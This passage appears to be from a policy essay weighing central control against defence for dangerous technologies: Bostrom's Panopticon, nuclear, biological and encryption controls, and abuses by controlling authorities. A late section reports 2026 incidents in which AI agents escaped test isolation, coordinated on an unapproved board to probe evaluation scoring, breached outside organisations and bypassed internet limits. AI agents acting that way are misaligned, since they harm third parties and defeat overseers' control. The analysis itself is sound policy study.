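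Governments can strengthen defences without deciding who may own a computer or a DNA synthesiser. They can buy masks, employ people to maintain free software and set air-quality rules for buildings. But Kapoor and Narayanan observe that this work needs legislation, steady funding and cooperation among many agencies, all of which the American government finds difficult. An order restricting a few AI companies is much easier to issue, and the companies bear most of the cost. A government may therefore choose restriction even where defence would work better.

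## The case for central control, and how well past controls worked

A government that prefers restriction to defence must decide whom to restrict. Proposals range from stopping some researchers from pursuing certain ideas to monitoring everyone on Earth and allowing a global authority to overrule governments.

| Proposal | Whom it restricts | What the controller has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Relinquishment of research | Researchers in the abandoned field | Check that laboratories have stopped |
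| Licences and background checks | Anyone who works with dangerous materials | Vet people and track materials |
| Dangerous tools offered only as a service | Anyone who would otherwise own the tool | Supervise a few suppliers |
| Preventive policing | Everyone | Notice and stop an attack during its preparation |
| Strong global governance | Everyone, including governments | Compel states to comply |

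### Giving up dangerous research

Joy settled on relinquishment, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, after he rejected defence as an alternative. He thought Drexler's active shield against replicators might malfunction and attack the biosphere, much as an immune system can attack its own body. He also thought nobody could build shields against engineered organisms and robots in time, and that their side effects would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves.

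His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. The weapons took enormous effort to create, but hostile states and terrorists could easily have copied them, so the United States was safer if nobody developed them.

Joy admitted that checking compliance would be harder for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, because companies pursue them for profit. A ban that directly affected only some researchers could therefore open a great many companies to inspection. He expected inspectors to look at computer networks as well as buildings, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He wanted new protections for trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to take an ethical oath and report violations, even at great personal cost.

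In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) shared these fears but rejected giving up whole fields. He asked whether anyone would tell cancer patients that research on engineered treatments had stopped because somebody might misuse it. He also argued that nanotechnology came from a trend towards smaller parts in nearly every industry, so a government could not cancel it like a single project. He thought a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on the expertise.

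Kurzweil supported what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a Foresight Institute guideline against building machines that can replicate in a natural environment. Another was Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a machine must get the instructions for each copy from a secure central server and cannot replicate if the server does not send them.

A ban would slow even people working in secret, because they would have to manage without grants, published results, ordinary suppliers or customers. This weakens the argument that a ban would drive work underground. The argument is stronger when a determined government wants the banned technology, because a government can supply the funding, results, suppliers and customers itself.

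Bostrom also rejects general relinquishment and accepts the selective kind. General relinquishment would end nearly all invention everywhere, which he considers unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he thinks scientists should not work on laser enrichment of uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly compensate for easier access to bomb material. He has a good answer to scientists who say that somebody else will make the discovery anyway. If their work really didn't bring the discovery forward, it would waste money, and they should stop for that reason.

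### Licences and supervised suppliers

Licensing allows the work to continue but limits who may do it. American institutions that hold dangerous pathogens must assess whether staff with access to them are suitable, and federal agencies also vet these staff. Bostrom argues that someone who fails the checks can look for a country with weaker ones, and that the rules focus on microbe samples when information is increasingly the greater concern.

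Insiders are another problem. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. A National Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this. But if the FBI was right, the attacker was among those with the best official reasons to handle anthrax.

A stricter approach would let people buy the product of a dangerous tool but not the tool itself, as already happens with closed AI models. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order for everyone, so that nobody else would need a synthesiser. He doubts that the benefits of amateur biology, such as houseplants that glow in the dark, justify spreading the ability to misuse it. His proposal goes further than the new American screening policy, under which laboratories may still own synthesisers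 with built-in locks.

A regulator can inspect ten suppliers far more easily than ten thousand laboratories, and the suppliers can update their checks overnight. But researchers have to wait for deliveries, reveal their designs to an outside company and rely on it to keep serving them.

### Why Bostrom thinks partial controls are not enough

Bostrom recommends many of these measures but argues that none would work against every dangerous technology that might be invented. Keeping information secret fails when someone else rediscovers it. Restricting materials fails if they are as common as glass and batteries. The threat of punishment does not deter people who are willing to die, even if the police catch every offender. Changing people's motives does not help if a single remaining attacker could cause a catastrophe. This leaves him with preventive policing and global governance.

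His answer is preventive policing for Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which a few individuals could devastate civilisation, and global governance for Type-2a vulnerabilities, in which states have a reason to strike each other. A global authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to make sure nobody rebuilt them. It could also compel states to cut emissions in a Type-2b case such as severe global warming. Officials would not need to watch individuals closely in that case, because they could punish polluters afterwards.

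Policing within states and treaties between them cannot replace each other. A state with perfect control over its citizens may still go to war, and Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. A treaty that every state obeys will not stop one person working in secret unless the states can find him. The world would need both to guard against a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, because one country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else.

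The argument shows that weaker measures would not prevent some possible dangers, but not that any of them will arise. It also covers defence only briefly. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability ends when people can affordably stop the damage. So if clean air and fast vaccines could contain an engineered epidemic, there would be much less need to police everyone who might start one.

Policing might not work either. Bostrom says its success depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how much of the preparation is observable, and whether an observer can tell the preparation apart from legitimate activity. Telling them apart is hard in biology, because a camera in a laboratory would mostly show people moving clear liquids between small tubes, whatever they were making.

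### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. He chose the tag's name for its Orwellian sound. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. It sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, an official at a monitoring station watches the recording and can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only where other sensors cover them. Software blurs intimate body parts, and AI and human supervisors watch the officials for abuse.

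According to Bostrom, if this cost about $140 per person per year, the whole world could have it for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. His paper appeared in 2019 and does not specify how he measured GDP. Worldmapper's *The World in 2018* (2018) gives a population of 7.6 billion, so the annual bill would have been

7.6 billion × $140 = $1.06 trillion

FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* puts world GDP in 2018 at $87.2 trillion at market exchange rates, which makes the cost more than 1 per cent of GDP. Worldmapper puts GDP at $131 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower prices in poorer countries, and by that measure the claim is true. The 2025 figures per person come from StatisticsTimes' *Gross World Product per capita* (2025).

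| Year and measure | World GDP | Cost as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, market exchange rates | $87.2 trillion | 1.22% |
| 2018, purchasing power parity | $131 trillion | 0.81% |
| 2025, market exchange rates | $14,554 per person | 0.96% |
| 2025, purchasing power parity | $25,955 per person | 0.54% |

Cameras and chips sell at world prices, so market exchange rates are the better measure for them, while purchasing power parity is better for the wages of local officials. By 2025 the claim was true on both measures, assuming the price was still $140. On either measure, the cost would be large but affordable. For comparison, governments spent about $1.8 trillion on their armed forces in 2018.

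The $140 figure is the weakest part of the calculation, because Bostrom offers it as a price the system might fall to, without working out the costs. Much would depend on false alarms. If the AI wrongly flagged each person once a month, and each official worked 1,800 hours a year and took five minutes to check a flag, the world would need about 4 million officials. If it wrongly flagged each person once a day, the world would need about 130 million. At an illustrative $10,000 a year each, their pay alone would exceed the entire budget.

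Bostrom thinks the system might save money by nearly eliminating many crimes. A cheaper version would tag only people already under suspicion. He also suggests that universal tags could look mild compared with what frightened governments might do without them. After the destruction of a few cities, the public might support locking up anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting another attack, even if that meant jailing about a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

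He does not conclude that anyone should build the Panopticon. His paper deliberately omits most of the disadvantages, and he says readers should not infer that they are minor. He acknowledges that such monitoring could protect despots from rebellion and that a captured world government might never allow a better system to emerge. The argument adds a reason for surveillance and global governance, and the strength of that reason depends on how likely it is that the world is vulnerable. It applies only to acts that an overwhelming majority strongly opposes, and does not support using the same powers for ordinary politics.

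Bostrom's most troubling argument is that a reliable system would take years to build, but a newly published discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He concedes that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", but suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. It might, but a panicked government could also take over the careful project.

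Global governance could take forms other than a world parliament. Bostrom says that, for the argument about vulnerability, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution in an emergency. Many people who would accept an international agency would presumably object to one country having that much power.

### One regime, or a few powerful states?

Most proposals stop well short of this. Baum argued in *Seven Reasons For Integrated Emerging Technologies Governance* (2013) that a single set of institutions should cover all emerging technologies. He had noticed at a conference on risk that talks about synthetic biology and nanotechnology kept raising the same issues.

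Several of Baum's reasons concern shared expertise. One forecasting team could look for dangers in every field, and one group of specialists could weigh benefits against harms. Other reasons are political, since legislators who know little science would have to pass one law instead of many, and officials would need to build relationships with companies, universities and campaigners only once. Baum also wanted common rules for inspecting secretive laboratories and protecting employees who report dangerous work.

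His remaining reason is that the risks all come from research and development, so a regulator could concentrate on a few specialists. Climate change, by contrast, results from the ordinary actions of billions of people. The argument fits the development of a new AI model well, but not the model's use once its weights are public and anyone can run it.

Baum makes a reasonable case for sharing forecasters and whistleblower rules. But inspectors who can find a hidden enrichment plant would not know how to check a DNA company's screening software, so a single regime would still need separate specialists for each technology. His reasons for a single regime are also mostly about efficiency, and a network of national agencies could achieve some of the same efficiency.

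In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) concentrate on AI and on states. They fear that the spread of AI systems with expert skill in hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Their programme for preventing this draws on the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and has three parts. Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and keeping them from dangerous users. Information security means protecting model weights from theft. AI security means building safeguards into the models that make them hard to misuse.

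The paper proposes that rival states rely on deterrence, with a country threatening to sabotage a competitor's AI project if it sees that competitor close to overwhelming superiority. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics of this proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Deterrence could conflict with efforts to track chips, because a government asked to cooperate in the tracking might fear that it was helping a rival choose targets for sabotage.

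Toner's objection that falling costs would eventually bring ordinary computer owners under such controls also applies here, as does Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about leaks. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that even a temporary delay is valuable, and Toner would agree. But information security protects only weights that the developer wants to keep secret, so it would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

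Several international proposals for AI were still unresolved in late 2026. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses evidence. Neither body can inspect a company or stop a training run. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. That September, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026.

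In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty that went much further. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit some research. It is the closest of these proposals to strong global governance, though it comes from a research group rather than a government.

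### Nuclear materials

Governments considered something similar for nuclear technology. In June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international agency would have taken over the most dangerous nuclear work. The United Nations never adopted it. Joy quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought Bernard Baruch doomed the plan by insisting on sanctions, though Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949.

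States later built a weaker system. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. They declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors measure it, compare it with the records and install seals and cameras. If material is missing, the agency can report the state to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it.

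In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, which exposed a gap in existing controls. In response, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common conditions for sales. The Soviet Union and the United States both joined, despite the Cold War, because neither wanted more nuclear-armed states.

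In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Bostrom counted nine such countries in 2019 and noted that no group outside government is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

The system has also failed several times. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. They had missed it partly because they checked only the sites Iraq declared. A 1997 protocol gave them wider access in countries that accepted it. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and for months afterwards inspectors could not verify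 where the uranium was.

Inspections were only part of the reason nuclear weapons spread slowly. Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and bombs are expensive. The controls also did much less to restrain states that already had weapons. Bostrom estimates that the world has spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, and cites one study's estimate that the superpowers had a less than 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war. Other scholars he cites think the danger was always low.

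This is the best evidence that controls can keep a catastrophic weapon away from small groups for decades. It is much weaker evidence that a central authority must run them, because states rejected the central agency in 1946 and achieved most of this control through a treaty, export rules and pressure from powerful governments.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members may not develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, and they must prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. Nearly every country has joined. But the treaty has no inspectors and no routine way to check whether members comply. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

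The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, joined it, and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

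Joy called the American renunciation of biological weapons a "shining example of relinquishment" and thought earlier work on the Biological Weapons Convention would help verify compliance with his own proposal. The American decision supports him, since the United States gave up a large programme. The Soviet Union's secret programme supports Kurzweil's warning that prohibited work will continue in secret. But it took a superpower to hide a programme that large, so the Soviet case is little evidence of whether a small group could do the same.

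Negotiators spent six years drafting a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defensive research. Both objections come from the technology, since a fermenter can make vaccine one month and a weapon the next, and an attacker could destroy a small stock before inspectors arrived. Members instead exchange annual declarations about their laboratories and vaccine plants, though many fail to submit them. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how the system would work.

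The treaty has still achieved something. No government now openly claims a right to have biological weapons, and a military scientist asked to make them knows the work is illegal. That may discourage a government that cares about its reputation, but it would not have deterred Aum Shinrikyo.

### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the United States classified strong encryption software as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. Americans could use it within the country but generally needed a licence to export it. The government feared that foreign states, criminals and terrorists would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence.

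Companies could fairly easily export encryption weakened to a 40-bit key. Such a key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and a computer can try them all. In 1995 a French student did this in eight days with spare time on about 120 computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 56-bit keys that the government later allowed more widely were 65,536 times as hard to break. In 1998 campaigners broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

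Strong encryption spread anyway. Phil Zimmermann had released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case without charges. Because the rules treated printed books differently from software, his supporters could publish the code as a book, which people overseas scanned back into computers. When the mathematician Daniel Bernstein went to court over his right to publish an encryption program, federal judges ruled that the Constitution protected code as speech. Foreign companies also sold their own encryption products, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 such products from 35 countries.

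The US government gave up most of its controls on encryption exports in January 2000. The controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary software for several years, which may have helped American intelligence, but they never kept it from determined users. The weakened versions made for export were still a security risk in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys, which had become easy to break.

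Encryption is mainly protective, so this failure didn't cause a catastrophe and may well have made people safer. But it is discouraging evidence about whether a government can contain software.

### What made controls succeed or fail

Five conditions seem to account for much of the difference.

| Condition | Nuclear materials | Biological weapons | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scarce input | Yes | No | No |
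| Visible activity | Mostly | Rarely | No |
| Few innocent uses | Yes, at weapons grade | No | No |
| Few suppliers | Yes | No | No |
| Shared interest among states | Largely | In public, but not always in secret | No |
| Result | Slow spread among states | A strong norm and serious cheating | A few years' delay |

Three cases cannot show how much each condition matters, especially when one meets nearly all of them and another meets none. Chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, help separate the conditions. They had many legitimate uses in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, yet countries have eliminated almost all production since agreeing on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. A few large companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes. Cheating could also be detected. In 2018, scientists measuring the air noticed an unexpected rise in emissions, and they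 later traced much of it to eastern China. So a product with many legitimate uses can be controlled if its users have an alternative.

How well controls work also depends on how much harm one leak can do. A nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of fissile material, so a thief who steals a few grams is still far from having one and can't copy what he stole to make more. Someone who steals an encryption program or a microbe can reproduce it. Controls on things that can be reproduced therefore have to be much more reliable than controls on uranium to give the same protection.

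| | Scarce input | Visible activity | Few innocent uses | Few suppliers | Shared interest among states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis | Partly | To the supplier, but less so with benchtop machines | No | Partly, and many are small | Fairly strong |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | None known | Unknown | No | None yet, but possibly many soon after the first | Weak, if the first owner gains a military advantage |
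| AI chips | Yes | Factories and large data centres, but not single chips | No | Yes | Weak between the United States and China |
| Published model weights | No | No | No | Few original developers, but anyone can copy | Divided |

Of these technologies, AI chips are the most like nuclear materials, partly because a stolen chip cannot copy itself. But controls on chips lack the shared interest that brought the Soviet Union into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China has no reason to help enforce rules meant to hold it back, and it has good reason to build its own chip factories. It might cooperate on rules meant only to keep large numbers of chips from criminals and terrorists, but the United States would have to separate those rules from its competition with China.

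To restrict published AI model weights, a government would have to control every copy, as with encryption software. Weights are even harder to control, because encryption users in the 1990s often had to find and install special software, whereas millions of people already download AI models for ordinary work.

DNA synthesis falls between these extremes. It has too many harmless uses to ban, but screening allows nearly all of them to continue, just as substitutes allowed people to keep their refrigerators. States also have a stronger common interest in controlling DNA synthesis than in controlling chips, because an epidemic would spread across borders. The number of suppliers is the condition governments can most easily change, because they can bar laboratories from buying from companies that do not screen.

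Atomically precise manufacturing has no known choke point, but its designers might be able to create one. Under Merkle's broadcast architecture, every new machine would depend on instructions from a server, much as a reactor depends on fuel. This would work only if everyone who built the first factories adopted it and nobody later used one of those factories to build another without the restriction.

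## The risks that central control creates

Whoever ran the server in Merkle's broadcast architecture could stop every molecular factory in the world, and so could anyone who broke into it or bribed its staff. The server would be a single point of failure, a component whose error, capture or misuse brings down the whole system. A governing authority can also be a single point of failure, and it could do as much damage as the attackers it was meant to stop.

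A controlling authority could cause a catastrophe in four ways.

| Failure | What happens | A smaller case |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Dangerous material escapes from the authority's own facilities | Anthrax from a Soviet military plant killed people in Sverdlovsk in 1979 |
| Misuse by members | Officials use their powers for forbidden purposes | Staff of the US National Security Agency spied on their partners |
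| Capture by outsiders | Hackers, plotters or interest groups take over the authority's powers | Intruders used a Greek phone company's wiretapping system against the prime minister |
| Permanent oppression | Nobody can remove the rulers | One family has ruled North Korea since 1948 |

Precautions against one failure can make another worse. Strict obedience, for example, makes it harder for a junior official to misuse his powers but easier for a ruler to do so.

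### Whom power attracts

Foresight Institute points out that a world authority, proposed because a few individuals may be malicious, would also consist of individuals. If some of them were malicious, the authority's surveillance and weapons would let them do far more harm than they could do alone. Foresight expects such people to be more common at the top than in the general population, because power attracts those who want to abuse it. As the power at stake grows, people compete harder for it, and it becomes less likely that all the competitors mean well. Even honest leaders would become targets for takeover and extortion.

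This argument is more convincing for a world ruler than for a clerk who checks DNA orders, because few people would scheme to get the clerk's job. Foresight also gives no data on how often bad candidates win. But one such win might be enough if the winner could then abolish the rules for removing him.

Hanson's objection applies even to well-meaning rulers. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, published on Overcoming Bias, he imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies if it ever turns suicidal. Even if the risk is only 0.1 per cent a month, the person has just a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 months, or about 83 years. Hanson thinks governments face a similar problem, because sooner or later one may make a fatal misjudgement and refuse to listen to reason. When one of many powers destroys itself, the others take over its territory and resources, but nobody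 would be left to do so if a world government destroyed itself.

One reader replied that governments don't change their minds at random, and that elections every few years make it hard for a brief mood to take over. The reader also noted that the United States and Russia can already do worldwide damage, so having fewer such powers might be safer.

The second point shows that Hanson's argument depends on a condition. Suppose each power has a 10 per cent chance of destroying itself over a century, independently of the others.

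| Arrangement | Chance that everyone is destroyed |
|---|---|
| One world government | 10% |
| Five powers, each able to destroy only itself | 0.001% |
| Five powers, each able to destroy everyone | 41% |

Hanson's argument is strong for bad economic policy or a mistaken ideology, because a power that adopts one can ruin only itself, which makes having many powers much safer. The argument is weak for nuclear weapons and contagious diseases, because having many powers is much more dangerous when any of them can ruin the world.

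### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme had 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Its standby factories could together have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. Kenneth Alibek, a defector and former deputy director of Biopreparat, estimated that about 70,000 people worked on biological weapons, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

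Even the Soviet Union's leaders did not fully control its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg says that military officials habitually lied to Mikhail Gorbachev and the Politburo. Gorbachev knew that the programme was illegal, and denied its existence to American and British leaders. Those leaders and their officials pressed him to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Biopreparat's own managers lacked the clearance to learn about the most important decisions.

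*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that the Sverdlovsk accident killed at least 68 people and happened because maintenance staff at the anthrax plant failed to replace a filter in a vent. The military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* notes that the authorities might have saved more lives if they had known.

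Boris Yeltsin, then the region's Communist Party chief, later said that the head of the KGB had ordered the production facilities scrapped, but that officials moved the work elsewhere. According to Wampler and Blanton, the replacement plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

The official story about contaminated meat lasted for more than a decade. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, called it plausible in 1988. He changed his mind after Russia let his team visit in 1992 and 1993. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site.

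Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, which limited the deaths. In 1937 a Soviet weapons scientist infected himself with plague, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died, but Zilinskas says the health authorities acted quickly enough to stop the disease from spreading further. In 1977 an influenza strain reappeared that was almost identical to one from around 1950. Many virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a failed vaccine trial. By one estimate, the resulting pandemic killed about 700,000 people.

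Foreign countries were an important check on the Soviet programme because scientists could defect to them, and foreign governments could then confront Moscow. A world government would remove this check, because there would be no other country to defect to.

The case also offers some support for control. Leitenberg finds that the programme led to virtually no proliferation, so the state that hid these weapons from its treaty partners also kept them from small groups. But it is unclear whether the work ever fully stopped. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote, and the Washington Times (2025) reports that the American government accuses Russia of still running an offensive programme that grew out of the Soviet one.

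American agencies also acted without the knowledge of their own government. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971. Leitenberg calls it "incomprehensibly foolish", although he concludes that the lie did not affect the Soviet decision to break the treaty.

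### Live anthrax in the post

A democratic government with a defensive programme can also lose track of dangerous material. The US Army's laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah sent other laboratories anthrax that it had supposedly killed with radiation. According to GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, the laboratory made 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015.

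Dugway's own tests missed the live spores for years. PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax* reports that a commercial laboratory in Maryland discovered them, and that shipments had gone to all fifty states and nine countries. When the Pentagon tested 33 of the batches still at Dugway, 17 contained live anthrax, according to U.S. Forces Korea. CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* quotes the deputy defence secretary calling the affair "a massive institutional failure". The Pentagon's review had by then counted 86 outside laboratories, fewer than half the final total.

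Nobody fell ill, partly because the samples contained very few live spores, but the Army could not identify one cause that explained the failure. Dugway may not be unusual. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that nobody knew how many similar incidents had occurred, because reporting rules did not require laboratories to identify them.

The Pentagon disclosed the problem at Dugway and published its review within months of the discovery, and Congress later sent auditors to see whether the laboratory had improved. Moscow, by contrast, did not admit the Sverdlovsk accident until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Openness made the error at Dugway much harder to hide once an outsider had found it, though it did not prevent the error or reveal it quickly.

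### Surveillance in the wrong hands

The staff who run monitoring systems can also misuse them. In 2013 the inspector general of the National Security Agency reported twelve proven cases since 2003 in which employees had deliberately abused its surveillance powers, several of them to spy on current or former partners. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that FBI staff had improperly searched a foreign-intelligence database about 278,000 times, including for information on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

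Outsiders can take over such systems too. In 2004 and 2005, intruders turned on the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into several phone companies and copied some information that police had requested under court orders.

Foresight Institute makes the same point about Google, whose stored emails would attract foreign hackers and government demands even if its employees never abused them. Bostrom's Panopticon would hold recordings of nearly everything everyone did, so it would be the most valuable target in the world. If it employed 4 million officials, as in the cheaper staffing estimate above, and one in a thousand abused the system, there would be 4,000 abusers each year.

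### How states compare with small groups

States have done far more damage than small groups have.

| | States | Small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Largest biological weapons programme | About 70,000 people in the Soviet Union, by Alibek's estimate | A small team within Aum Shinrikyo |
| Deaths from a biological release | At least 68 from the Sverdlovsk accident alone | Five from the anthrax letters of 2001 |
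| Deadliest acts of any kind | Tens of millions of deaths, in the Second World War and in the famine during China's Great Leap Forward | Nearly 3,000 deaths, on 11 September 2001 |

One Soviet accident killed over thirteen times as many people as the deadliest modern biological attack attributed to an individual or small group. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins carried out that attack, it too came from inside a government laboratory.

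*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* uses the history of mass killing to argue that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. It notes that the Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and that governments have caused many of the worst disasters within their own borders. None of its examples reaches Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity, but the deaths caused by small groups fall much further short of it.

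This record shows what states do with great destructive power, but it is much weaker evidence about what small groups would do, because they have hardly ever had such power. A world authority might prevent wars between states, which account for many of these deaths. But it would do nothing to prevent a government from killing its own people, and it would remove the foreign armies that have sometimes stopped such killing.

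### When AI laboratories lost control of their own agents

Several incidents in 2026 cast doubt on closed AI developers' reason for restricting access, which is that they expect to handle dangerous models more safely than the public would.

Between 11 and 13 July, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents, AI systems that act with little supervision, had probably carried out the attack during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI described the events in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

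METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

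Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training and queried an outside chatbot. A broad pause in training followed, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

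These failures show that a model can act outside the company that developed it even when its weights are private. The developer has the most capable system before anyone else and tests the abilities most likely to cause harm. OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents only after the victim had made the attack public. Trusting a few developers therefore means relying on their ability to contain their models as well as on their intentions, and outsiders have good reason to inspect both.

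However, the incidents do not show that wide release would be safer. Suppose every organisation running such agents has a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach each year. With five organisations, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 10 per cent. With 500, at least one breach is almost certain. Many of those 500 would also have less security expertise than OpenAI or Anthropic. And OpenAI could pause its own models, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot pause copies that other people hold.

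The incidents are also relevant to automated surveillance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that the Panopticon would give an AI system access to recordings of nearly everyone and a way to call out armed police. That danger was mostly theoretical in 2022, but two leading developers have since failed to contain agents with far less authority than this system would have.

### Rule that nobody can end

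In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examines why most dictatorships end and whether totalitarian rule could last. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China loosened their systems after Stalin and Mao died and leaders less committed to total control took over. People could also compare their own lives with better ones in freer countries.

A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbours. Caplan thought technology could also remove the problem of succession, for example by letting rulers live much longer or detect disloyal subordinates. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that such a government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25 per cent if it fell to one.

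Caplan presented these numbers as guesses. Comparing them is more useful than looking at any one alone, because the differences show how much he thought the existence of other countries matters. But foreign examples do not always bring a regime down. North Korea has survived beside a much richer and freer South Korea, partly by preventing its people from learning about life there.

Rulers have also depended on the people who carry out their orders. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, the plotters by some accounts briefly held all three briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear strike. Yet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

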